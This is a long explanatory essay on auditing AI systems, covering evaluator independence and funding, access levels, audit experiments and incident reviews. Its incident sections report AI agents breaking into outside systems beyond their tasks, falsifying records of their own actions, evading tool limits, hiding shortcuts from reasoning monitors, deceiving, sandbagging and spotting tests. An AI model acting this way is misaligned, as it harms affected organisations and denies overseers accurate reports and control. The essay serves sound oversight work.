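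Other features of the experiment fit AI less well. A second instrument on the same smokestack should give a similar reading, and the law sets the pollution limit. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that rerunning a test of a frontier model may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure. Even then, the model's answers vary from run to run. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors, and the same report says few organizations can assess frontier models rigorously. Hiring tools are more like Gujarat's factories because there are many vendors and the selection rate is easy to recompute.

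Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish polluters, an advantage that an AI evaluator may not have.

### Two audits of hiring software

Contracts can supply some independence where no regulator assigns the auditor. The audits of HireVue and pymetrics show which terms help.

| Term | ORCAA's audit of HireVue | The university team's audit of pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the auditor | HireVue | pymetrics |
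| Who controlled the findings | HireVue managed publication | The contract barred pymetrics from editing them |
| Who could read the report | People who accepted HireVue's legal agreement | Anyone, apart from proprietary details |
| Who wrote it | ORCAA | University researchers and several pymetrics employees |

The difference in publication terms mattered. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicting accounts of the HireVue audit as their example of how a company can manipulate a consultant's work when it controls the release. The pymetrics contract removed that danger, but the company's critics still objected to the funding and to the employees listed as authors.

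Their second objection, to the shared authorship, is stronger. Employees who help write a paper can shape it without a right to edit it, so this undid part of what the contract had secured. The university team could easily have avoided the problem by publishing the audit alone and leaving pymetrics to describe its product in a separate paper. The objection to funding is harder to resolve, because somebody has to pay for the work, and rejected applicants are unlikely to do so.

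Neither set of publication terms affects what the auditors ask. Critics have accused companies including HireVue of focusing on fairness while drawing attention away from harder questions, such as whether the product works. An employer should find out who chose the question for such an audit before reading its findings.

### Who funds frontier evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 75 system cards, the reports developers publish about testing their models, and links each evaluation they cite to an evaluator and its funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 by outsiders. The same few outside evaluators appear across developers, and some take money from companies they help evaluate. The funding comes from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

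Developers do much of their testing to find faults, not to persuade anyone, so the high internal share isn't alarming in itself. The count also covers only what developers chose to cite and what funders disclosed. The concentration of funding is more troubling, because evaluators who share a donor may also share its view of which risks deserve attention. If they overlook the same things as a result, a second audit adds little.

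Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects to personal ties as well as funding in the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations. He links many of its members to funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI, and describes staff who move between developers, donors and evaluators. The head of one evaluator, Guidelight, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run the AI program at a grantmaker, Longview Philanthropy. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports political attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism.

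None of this proves that any finding is wrong. Former employees of developers are also among the few people who know how frontier models work, so excluding them all would leave very few qualified reviewers.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The Forum's written standard for independence is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from December 2025, and Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist.

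As Adan and colleagues summarize it, AEF-1 asks whether an evaluator had enough access, computing power and time, and whether it controlled the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. At minimum, the evaluator must be free to send the model any query. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator," so such control is disqualifying. For lesser conflicts of interest, section 2.4 requires only disclosure.

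SecureBio, a biosecurity evaluator that helped develop AEF-1, has published its own way of applying it. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses whether they did. It never accepts money that depends on the results. Developers see its report before publication and can flag confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavorable. If SecureBio withholds anything, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. These rules handle payment and editing well, but a developer can still decline to invite SecureBio back.

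Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the conflict rules have many gaps. The checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor, but not anyone who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or is waiting for an offer. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found, citing METR's own disclosures, that one evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No." Someone who read only that answer would not have learned of the talks.

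Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 covers control by the developer under review but not by its rivals. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panelist with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

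His remaining complaints concern relatives and colleagues, donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the hope of future access.

People involved in the project responded to his first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which he then criticized. The AI Evaluator Forum had already gone further on rivals in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking that no frontier AI company own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. This would rule out control by a competitor, though perhaps not a minority investment like the one in Goodfire. The letter also calls for evaluators to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, but it doesn't mention job offers or recent employment.

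The employment gap is the most embarrassing of these objections and the easiest to fix, since one line about jobs held in the past few years and any current job talks would be enough. The hope of future access is much harder to deal with, because disclosing it does not make the developer any more likely to invite a critic. To change that, someone other than the developer would have to invite the evaluators.

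### Who should choose and pay

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, would let developers decide when to call on outsiders and how deeply those outsiders should look. It describes three uses for them. *Confirmation* checks the developer's own tests and reasoning, for example by rerunning a test whose result fell just short of a danger threshold. *Robustness* work tests the same safety claim by methods the outsider chooses. *Supplementation* adds expertise the company lacks, such as that of a biologist who can judge whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon. The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model well short of dangerous abilities.

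Letting developers choose their own reviewers is reasonable for supplementation, where the developer is the customer and suffers from bad advice. It is less reasonable for confirmation, because the company is picking who checks its own claims, as Gujarat factories did before the experiment. The Frontier Model Forum does ask for "independence of judgment," but letting the developer choose does nothing to protect it. Laws can leave the same weakness in place. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit, which still leaves the developer to hire its own auditor.

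Two proposals would loosen the financial tie between evaluators and developers. The first, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, calls on frontier companies to pool their money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would gather the fund's founding members and supply the first capital. An evaluator would then depend less on any single developer, but it might still worry about offending the whole industry, particularly if the industry's association ran the fund.

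The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against set standards, fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits. Of the plans, this is the closest to the Gujarat reform, and the clearinghouse could add back-checks fairly easily because it would already know who had audited what. Its weakness is that the fees are opt-in, so the developer most likely to fail has the most reason to stay out, unless customers, insurers or the law give it a stronger reason to join.

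If accreditation standards cover only a few measurable hazards, an approved auditor can certify a product without examining the harm that matters most to its users. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly constructed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people."

### Which aims need a reviewer people believe

How much the reviewer's independence matters depends on whether the review is favorable or unfavorable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of hiring tools have a serious flaw, and that a reviewer finds 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report from a reviewer it trusts completely, the employer should estimate the chance of a flaw at about 8%. If it suspects that the reviewer hides half of what it finds, the figure is about 20%. If it thinks the reviewer would hide everything,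 the figure stays at 30%.

A report that the tool *is* flawed convinces the employer in either of the first two cases, because a reviewer who leans toward the vendor has no reason to invent a problem. The dispute over METR follows this pattern. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority and the two staffs are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Yet in May 2026 METR (2026) publicly criticized an Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, citing among other problems a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. If anything, the ties make that criticism more persuasive, though they would have counted against METR if it had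 found everything in order.

Readers will discount negative findings from a reviewer who wants the company to fail, such as a rival, unless they can check those findings.

Whoever commissions a review can therefore ask whether it would still be useful if its audience thought the worst of the reviewer.

- *Catching errors internally* survives. An engineer who can reproduce a fault doesn't need to trust the colleague who found it, although someone must stop a manager from burying it.
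- *Informing deployers* survives in part. An employer can rerun a selection-rate test on its own applicants, but it has to take the vendor's account of the training data on trust.
- *Verifying claims and compliance* fails. The reader is paying for justified confidence, and a reviewer whom nobody believes can't supply it.
- *Exposing harms publicly* survives if other people can repeat the test or inspect the records. It fails if the case rests on the word of the person making it.

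If the employer only wants the vendor to fix the tool before March, the vendor's staff may be the best reviewers available. If the employer expects to show a clean result to a court or to the applicants it turned away, it should hire a reviewer the vendor did not choose and cannot dismiss.

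## Deciding what the reviewer may see

Suppose the employer has hired a university team that the vendor did not choose, and the vendor offers the team only a login to its hiring tool. Whether the team should accept depends on what the employer wants to learn. With a login, the team can find out how often the tool selects women, but probably not why.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that it allows substantially more scrutiny than the black-box access most outside auditors had. They also asked auditors to report their level of access, because readers can't interpret an audit that found no problems without knowing what the auditor could examine.

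### What each kind of access can support

With black-box access, reviewers can prove that a failure exists by producing it. If two résumés differ only in the applicant's name and repeatedly get different scores, the vendor can't claim that the tool ignores names. Reviewers can also estimate how often a behavior occurs across a defined set of inputs.

Black-box tests can't show that a failure never happens. If a tool passes any résumé containing one secret eight-letter code, a reviewer who tries a million of the about 209 billion possible codes at random has roughly one chance in 200,000 of finding it. Black-box tests also give weak evidence about causes. Casper and colleagues note that a language model's explanation of its own answer often doesn't match how it reached the answer.

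With white-box access, reviewers can calculate which change to an input would push the model toward failure, instead of guessing. They can fine-tune the model to see whether an ability the developer suppressed comes back. They can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Reviewers with black-box access can only collect sample chats and look for flattery. Reviewers with white-box access would have much stronger evidence that the model can't adapt to a user's politics if they found no trace of those politics in its activations. But methods for reading activations are imperfect, and the weights don't show what happens to applicants after the tool has scored them.

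There are also intermediate levels of access. *Grey-box* access gives reviewers some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. *De facto white-box* access, as Casper and colleagues call it, lets reviewers run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but not copy the weights.

Outside-the-box access supports claims about how people built the system and what they knew. Reviewers of the hiring tool could check whether it learned from past decisions that favored men. If the vendor had taught the tool its secret code by example, they might find the code in the training data within minutes. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how OpenAI provided outside-the-box information about GPT-5 by answering an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. Such information comes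 from the developer, so a reviewer who can't check it against the system or its logs has to take the developer's word for it.

### When queries are enough

Later experiments suggest that Casper and colleagues are right about some questions and too pessimistic about others. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about each patient. They also made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. An AI auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, although it could only query the models. Letting it see the weights of two unflawed neural networks only slightly improved the accuracy of its description of them.

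Of the auditor's 1,089 checkable problem reports, 60% failed a check the researchers had set in advance, mostly because the problem was real but small. An ordinary script the researchers wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

Their last result shows that querying a model can't establish whether the patterns it has learned are true. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships it had found in the unflawed models, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, against 6% for pairs of facts chosen at random. It had described the models accurately, but the models were often wrong about patients. Similarly, the university team could learn from queries that the hiring tool favors people who have never been out of work. To learn whether those people do the job better, the team would need the employer's records of how past hires performed.

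A model with 25 inputs is far easier to map than a chatbot that accepts any text, so in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried three different tasks. They trained automated auditors and varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the auditor's computing capacity.

- To estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, extra queries and computing capacity helped more than deeper access.
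- To detect a developer who had swapped in the model's response to a different input, access to the model's internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, the first step inside the model helped a great deal and further steps added little. With kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, deeper access was not always better.

The first two tasks used small classifiers built for the experiment, so the exact trade-offs won't carry over to a commercial product. The general result is still useful in a negotiation. If the vendor refuses to open its model, the employer can ask for more queries instead, and may lose little by doing so in a selection-rate test. More queries are not an adequate substitute if the employer suspects the vendor of tampering with the responses.

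Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access because some models can detect when they are being tested and may then behave more safely. More queries would not solve this, since the model could recognize those as tests too.

### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues tested more directly how much access helps reviewers. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the team limited to queries did not.

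This experiment is weak evidence for deeper access, though people who want such access often cite it. Only one team was limited to queries, and its failure is compatible with almost any success rate, since even a method that works nineteen times in twenty will sometimes fail. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered. The experiment also included no harmless models, so it didn't test whether the teams would raise false alarms.

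In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI agent in place of human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time about its hidden behavior. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many different openings of raw text, without the usual chat format, for the target model to continue. White-box tools helped somewhat when models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but hardly at all when they had learned it from example conversations.

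This weakens the case for white-box access without refuting it. The agent often failed to make good use of evidence from its tools that a skilled person might have understood. None of the tools let it read the training data, which may have been what helped the successful team in 2025. Many commercial chat products don't let users give the model raw text to continue, so the winning "black-box" tool needs more access than an ordinary customer has.

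Both experiments are also limited because *AuditBench*'s designers planted the behaviors through narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools that find planted behaviors may not find ones that arise naturally. Deep access doesn't guarantee success either. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They classified only one correctly with access to the models' internals, and two when they could also train the models.

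### What METR saw at OpenAI

After an incident, the most important records may be unrelated to the model's weights. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, learned inside OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had posted to an unauthorized message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the reasoning the agents wrote out before acting. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

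They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work, rather than to steal the answers. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents falsified part of the record of their own actions.

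An outside tester could not have learned any of this by querying a public product, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

The records were incomplete at first. On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and got about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. To check what was missing, they sampled random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including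 some the team already had. These were chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. With them, the investigators could match 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in their records.

Other reviewers should copy this check, because authentic records can still be misleading. Until they received the larger set, the investigators did not know that agents had successfully falsified parts of the transcripts.

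They still could not verify several things. METR saw no sign that the transcripts had been redacted, but had to rely on OpenAI's statement that they had not. By the time OpenAI copied the message board, agents had enough control of its systems that they could probably have altered the board. Agents skilled enough to erase their own traces might have escaped notice. There was also too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making errors and being too charitable to the attackers. METR found no lies, but was not confident that it would have detected them.

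The agreed scope also limited the team to seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed before and one that OpenAI added about whether the test had contributed to the behavior. The team could not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Fortune (2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13, which matches the dates of nearly all the transcripts. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that the company may have limited the audit, citing press reports that it had dictated the terms.

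The investigation is therefore strong evidence about what these agents did and wrote during one week. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI.

### What the company asks for in return

Companies usually attach conditions to deep access, and they have real secrets to protect. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. It also admitted that its investigators knew a bad experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but its admission is evidence that the hope of future access can influence a report even when the reviewer isn't paid.

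Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, doubts that secrecy justifies excluding outsiders. She points out that reviewers get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her examples answer the claim that deep access is impossible, but regulators in those industries can demand to see records, while METR had to ask for them.

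Voluntary arrangements are expanding. OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log agents' misbehavior systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's investigation.

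The university team will face a smaller version of the same bargain when the vendor sends a nondisclosure agreement. Before signing, the team should get the right to publish the agreement's terms, including the questions it was not allowed to ask. Publishing the terms reveals no trade secrets, and readers need them to judge what it means when a report finds no problems.

### Ways to protect secrets

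The simplest safeguard is to make reviewers read sensitive material on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors for on-site visits to nuclear facilities. On-site reviewers can follow unexpected leads, and the weights never leave the building. However, reviewers can't take their notes with them unless the host agrees. After the first visit to OpenAI, METR's team had to wait until the next morning for OpenAI to send them the draft they had started writing there.

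Remote access can also protect the weights. In one arrangement that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors get full use of a mock model and mock data, develop their tests on those, and submit the tests to run on the real system. The auditors have to trust that the tests ran on that system. Developers also have to be careful about which outputs they return, because some would let auditors reconstruct the weights.

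Redaction works better if the reviewer tells readers how much the redacted material matters. METR's report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." OpenAI also allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked each paraphrase. Readers still can't see what is missing, but they know someone who saw it considers the conclusions sound. The reviewer should write the statement about redactions, and a contract signed before the work starts should guarantee its publication.

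Privacy-preserving computation goes further by letting two parties run a test without revealing their inputs to each other. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer loads its model, the evaluator loads secret test questions, and only the agreed scores come out. This keeps the developer from training its model on the questions and the evaluator from copying the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) announces a pilot of this kind of test in cryptographically secure environments. The approach suits a fixed set of questions, so it would have been little use to METR, which had to browse the records to find out what to ask. Someone must still confirm that the model in the enclave is the one customers use.

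### Access is not evidence

Reviewers who fight hard for access can start to treat getting it as the achievement. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a warning against this. The paper is about how to make evaluation results useful now that key AI companies have promised to let outside evaluators see their operations.

One test is whether the reviewer would have seen anything different if the claim were false. Suppose the vendor tries to show that its hiring tool doesn't discriminate by inviting the university team to read the source code. The code would probably look the same if the tool had learned to discriminate from past decisions, so reading it proves very little. Sending two thousand matched résumés through an ordinary login is much better evidence, though it seems less impressive. METR's first 285 or so transcripts fail the same test as evidence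 that the record was honest, because only the fuller set revealed the falsified entries.

A report should therefore say who selected the material, what share of the whole they selected, and whether the system tested was the one in use. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify, are based on a similar idea. The table below lists the minimum access that could support each aim, assuming reviewers also have enough time and queries. People who test a product uninvited may need legal protection to use even the access in the last row.

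| Aim | Minimum access | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause of an error before launch | White-box access, training data and earlier test results | How people will use the system |
| Tell an employer whether a tool suits its applicants | Black-box access to the exact version it will use, plus records of how past hires turned out | Whether the answer holds after an update |
| Verify a selection rate | Black-box access, with some check that the responses are genuine | Why the rates differ |
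| Verify how a developer trained or tested a system | Outside-the-box access to documents, logs and staff | How the system behaves now |
| Look for a hidden objective or dangerous ability | White-box access, including fine-tuning, plus training data | Whether a better search would have found one |
| Reconstruct an incident | Logs whose completeness the reviewer can check, plus interviews with staff | Why training produced the behavior |
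| Expose a harm publicly | Black-box access to the public product, or records from the people affected | The cause, and often the full extent |

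## Catching errors inside the organization

When the aim is to find and fix faults, the hiring tool's own engineers are usually the best reviewers, because they already have access to it and can start before it has rejected any applicants.

They also know things that were never written down. An engineer may remember that a colleague filled gaps in the employment records with zeros, so a year of maternity leave counts against an applicant. Staff may admit that kind of shortcut to a colleague but hesitate to tell an auditor who plans to publish.

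Above all, insiders can change the system. After Claude models broke into outside organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic added a classifier to detect when a model tries to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also paused some training and moved staff to security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

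### An internal audit, stage by stage

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues set out a procedure for using these advantages systematically. Most of them worked at Google, and they borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Their audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection (SMACTR). Each stage produces documents so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what. They illustrate the audit with an imaginary consulting firm that has two clients, one who wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse and another who wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles.

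*Scoping* comes before serious testing. The product team gives the auditors its requirements and a statement of the principles it claims to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which rates how severe each harm would be. The worst case for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed customer, while the screening tool could lead to a child's death or to the authorities wrongly splitting up a family.

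In *mapping*, the auditors find out who built each part of the system and record the names in a stakeholder map. They interview the engineers, because sensible local decisions can together produce a bad system. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from safety engineering that lists the foreseeable ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The photo booth is riskier than it first seemed, because it may not respond to autistic customers or people from cultures where smiling for a camera isn't customary.

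During *artifact collection*, the auditors mostly check which documents exist. They want a datasheet, which describes the training data and how the team gathered it, and a model card, which states the model's purpose and how well it performs for different groups. If a document is missing, they can sometimes make the product team write it, or they write it themselves. The photo booth's datasheet shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.

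In *testing*, the auditors try to make the system fail in the ways the FMEA predicted. They then rank each risk as high, medium or low by combining its likelihood with its severity.

During *reflection*, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and agree on a mitigation plan with the engineers. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and the auditors summarize the file in a report. The consulting firm might retrain the smile detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off by default, and it might cancel the child abuse tool.

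Applied to the hiring tool, with invented findings, the file might look like this.

| Stage | Main documents | A finding about the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Rejected applicants never learn that software scored them |
| Mapping | Stakeholder map, interview notes, first FMEA | Nobody is responsible for the step that fills in missing employment dates |
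| Artifact collection | Checklist, datasheet, model card | The training data stops in 2019 |
| Testing | Test results, ranked risks | Removing a one-year gap raises the score in 140 of 200 résumés |
| Reflection | Mitigation plan, design history file, summary report | A named engineer will fix the missing dates, and the launch moves to May |

The procedure doesn't cover how a company decides which systems to audit, so a company could examine its photo booth thoroughly and never audit its child abuse screening tool. Raji and colleagues expect engineers to ask how close to equal the error rates must be, but they leave the answer open. AI teams also revise their models quickly, so a careful audit file goes out of date. Because the worked cases are hypothetical, they can't show whether following the procedure helps companies catch more faults.

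### Three lines of defense

An internal audit also needs a place in the organization. Banks and many other large companies divide risk management among three groups, which they call the three lines of defense.

The *builders*, the first line, make the product and are responsible for the risks it creates. *Risk staff*, the second line, set limits, run their own tests and challenge the builders. At an AI developer, they include the safety, security and compliance teams. *Internal auditors*, the third line, check whether the other two groups do what the company believes they do. They neither build the product nor set the limits. At the hiring vendor, the engineers would measure the tool's impact ratio and a risk officer would set the minimum at 0.8. An internal auditor would check the records of ten past launches to see whether any went ahead below 0.8 and, if so, who approved them.

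The executive who overrode the risk staff might be the chief executive, which is why the internal auditors should report to the board. If that executive also sets the auditors' pay and edits their report, the directors may hear about the override late or never. The board or one of its committees should therefore approve the head auditor's appointment, budget and dismissal. Internal auditors in finance typically have free access to people and records throughout the company, and the head of internal audit decides how much evidence a conclusion needs.

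SMACTR doesn't fit neatly into one line because its auditors help the engineers write the mitigation plan. This help is useful, but someone else should then check whether the plan worked, so that the auditors aren't evaluating their own advice.

The third line also needs technical skill. When companies began to computerize their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept to manual procedures and worked "around the computer." Raji and colleagues recount that it took a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law, both in the 1970s, to make companies build controls more thoroughly into their accounting systems. An internal auditor who can confirm that every box on an AI launch checklist is ticked, but can't rerun a test, is in the same position as those early auditors.

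Reporting to the board doesn't help much if the directors want the launch as much as the chief executive. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that credible audits, including internal ones, need reporting lines that lead outside the company.

### What three developers found

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered this without an invitation to use the model. An invited evaluator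 might have found the same behavior but could not have canceled the release.

But a company that sets its own standard can also lower it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. To know whether it met the standard its predecessor missed, outsiders need the results of the same tests on both models, and enough influence over OpenAI to get them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement.

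An outsider with only the finished model would probably have made that error. Seeing the effect required knowledge of the training run and a way to detect shortcuts that the reasoning left out. Google used the mistake to explain why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Other developers may have made the same mistake without noticing or publishing it, and finding out will take outside pressure. The answer also matters to outside reviewers, since METR relied heavily on agents' written reasoning in its investigation at OpenAI.

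Anthropic's case began with an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. On July 18, 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The tip went to spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them.

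Philadelphia police had the fake murder tip in their records, but only Anthropic's records could connect it to an AI model. The dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) show that Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the whole delay "unacceptable." The first delay was a monitoring failure, which insiders have to fix. An outside deadline would help with the second, since it came from a decision about disclosure.

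Anthropic disclosed the tip in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic attributed most of this to "persistence," meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. It shut down the test that produced the tip, cut off internet access for all internal testing until its monitoring could reliably catch such behavior, and began to change Claude's training. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but readers can't check this with the affected organizations because the report omits their names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

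### How an outside request exposed a gap

Anthropic has found that its own searches can miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three break-ins, which Anthropic announced on July 30. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the scan had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in, from January.

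Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is limited evidence that the search is thorough. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. A harder test would be for someone outside the search team to plant 50 realistic fake incidents. If the search found every one, Anthropic could be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of incidents like those. The reviewer was also a version of the model under review, and METR had found that OpenAI's model judged its fellow agents too leniently in a similar role.

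The search results also included only cases at least as serious as the break-ins. Anthropic published the results on September 9 and found the police tip 19 days later.

Outsiders can catch this kind of behavior by running the model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The institute found that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. It published its findings in August. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which it tried to explain the behavior and examined what the runs revealed about the model.

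### How internal reviews fail

An internal review can fail without anyone lying, and it usually leaves signs that a director or an internal auditor can look for.

Managers may ignore a bad result. The same finding then turns up in the next audit, or someone closes it as an "accepted risk" without recording who accepted it. The people who report bad results sometimes leave. Google dismissed two of SMACTR's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, although it says Gebru resigned. Whatever the merits of each decision, colleagues who saw this had a reason to soften their next criticism.

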